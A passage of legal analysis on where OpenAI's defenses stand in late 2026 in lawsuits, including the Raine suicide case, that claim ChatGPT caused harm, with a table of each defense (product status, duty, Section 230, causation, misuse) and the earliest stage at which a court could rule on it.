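Courts have not ruled on several of OpenAI's defenses, partly because OpenAI has only listed them. One is the misuse defense in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, which Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. Listing a defense in an answer preserves it but does not ask the judge to decide it. To get a ruling, OpenAI would have to file a motion or wait for trial.

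Judge Schulman could decide on demurrer whether product liability law covers a chatbot, but not whether Adam would have died without ChatGPT, because that depends on evidence. The causation and misuse defenses will therefore probably have to wait for summary judgment or trial.

OpenAI may also have to disclose much of its evidence before the court rules on whether ChatGPT is a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that a defendant may face extensive discovery into its design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments even if it eventually wins on the law. OpenAI could ask Schulman to limit discovery until he has ruled on a demurrer. The plaintiffs could answer that they need the same records for their negligence claims.

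No court is known to have ruled on free speech or Section 230 in any of the mental health suits. The judge in Garcia's case also left the speech question open and did not address Section 230, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* notes. OpenAI's argument that it had no duty is also pending in the Florida State University suit, according to Law360. That case concerns violence against strangers, so a ruling for OpenAI might not help it much against a user who was harmed.

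No court has publicly ruled on whether a chatbot can break the medical licensing laws, so neither Rosenthal nor OpenAI can cite a decision on his main argument.

The table gives the status of each defense in early December 2026. "Not yet raised" means that no public account describes OpenAI making the argument in court.

| Defense | Status | Where it stands | Earliest likely stage for a ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
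| The federal suit should give way to the state suit | Rejected | Judge Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss Lyons on April 13, 2026 | Already decided |
| ChatGPT is a service, not a product | Undecided | OpenAI has argued this in the coordinated cases | Demurrer |
| OpenAI had no duty to protect the person harmed | Undecided | Pending in the Florida State University suit; no known ruling in the mental health suits | Demurrer |
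| Section 230 protects OpenAI | Undecided | Listed in OpenAI's answer to the Raines | Demurrer |
| The First Amendment protects ChatGPT's replies | Undecided | Apparently raised in the Florida State University litigation; unclear in the mental health suits | Demurrer |
| ChatGPT did not cause the harm | Undecided | Listed in OpenAI's answer to the Raines | Summary judgment |
| The user misused ChatGPT, broke its terms or shared the fault | Undecided | Listed in OpenAI's answer to the Raines | Summary judgment or trial |
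| Medical licensing laws do not cover a chatbot | Not yet raised | Licensing claims pending in several suits | Demurrer |
| The AI system acted autonomously | Not yet raised | AB 316 may bar this defense | Motion before trial |
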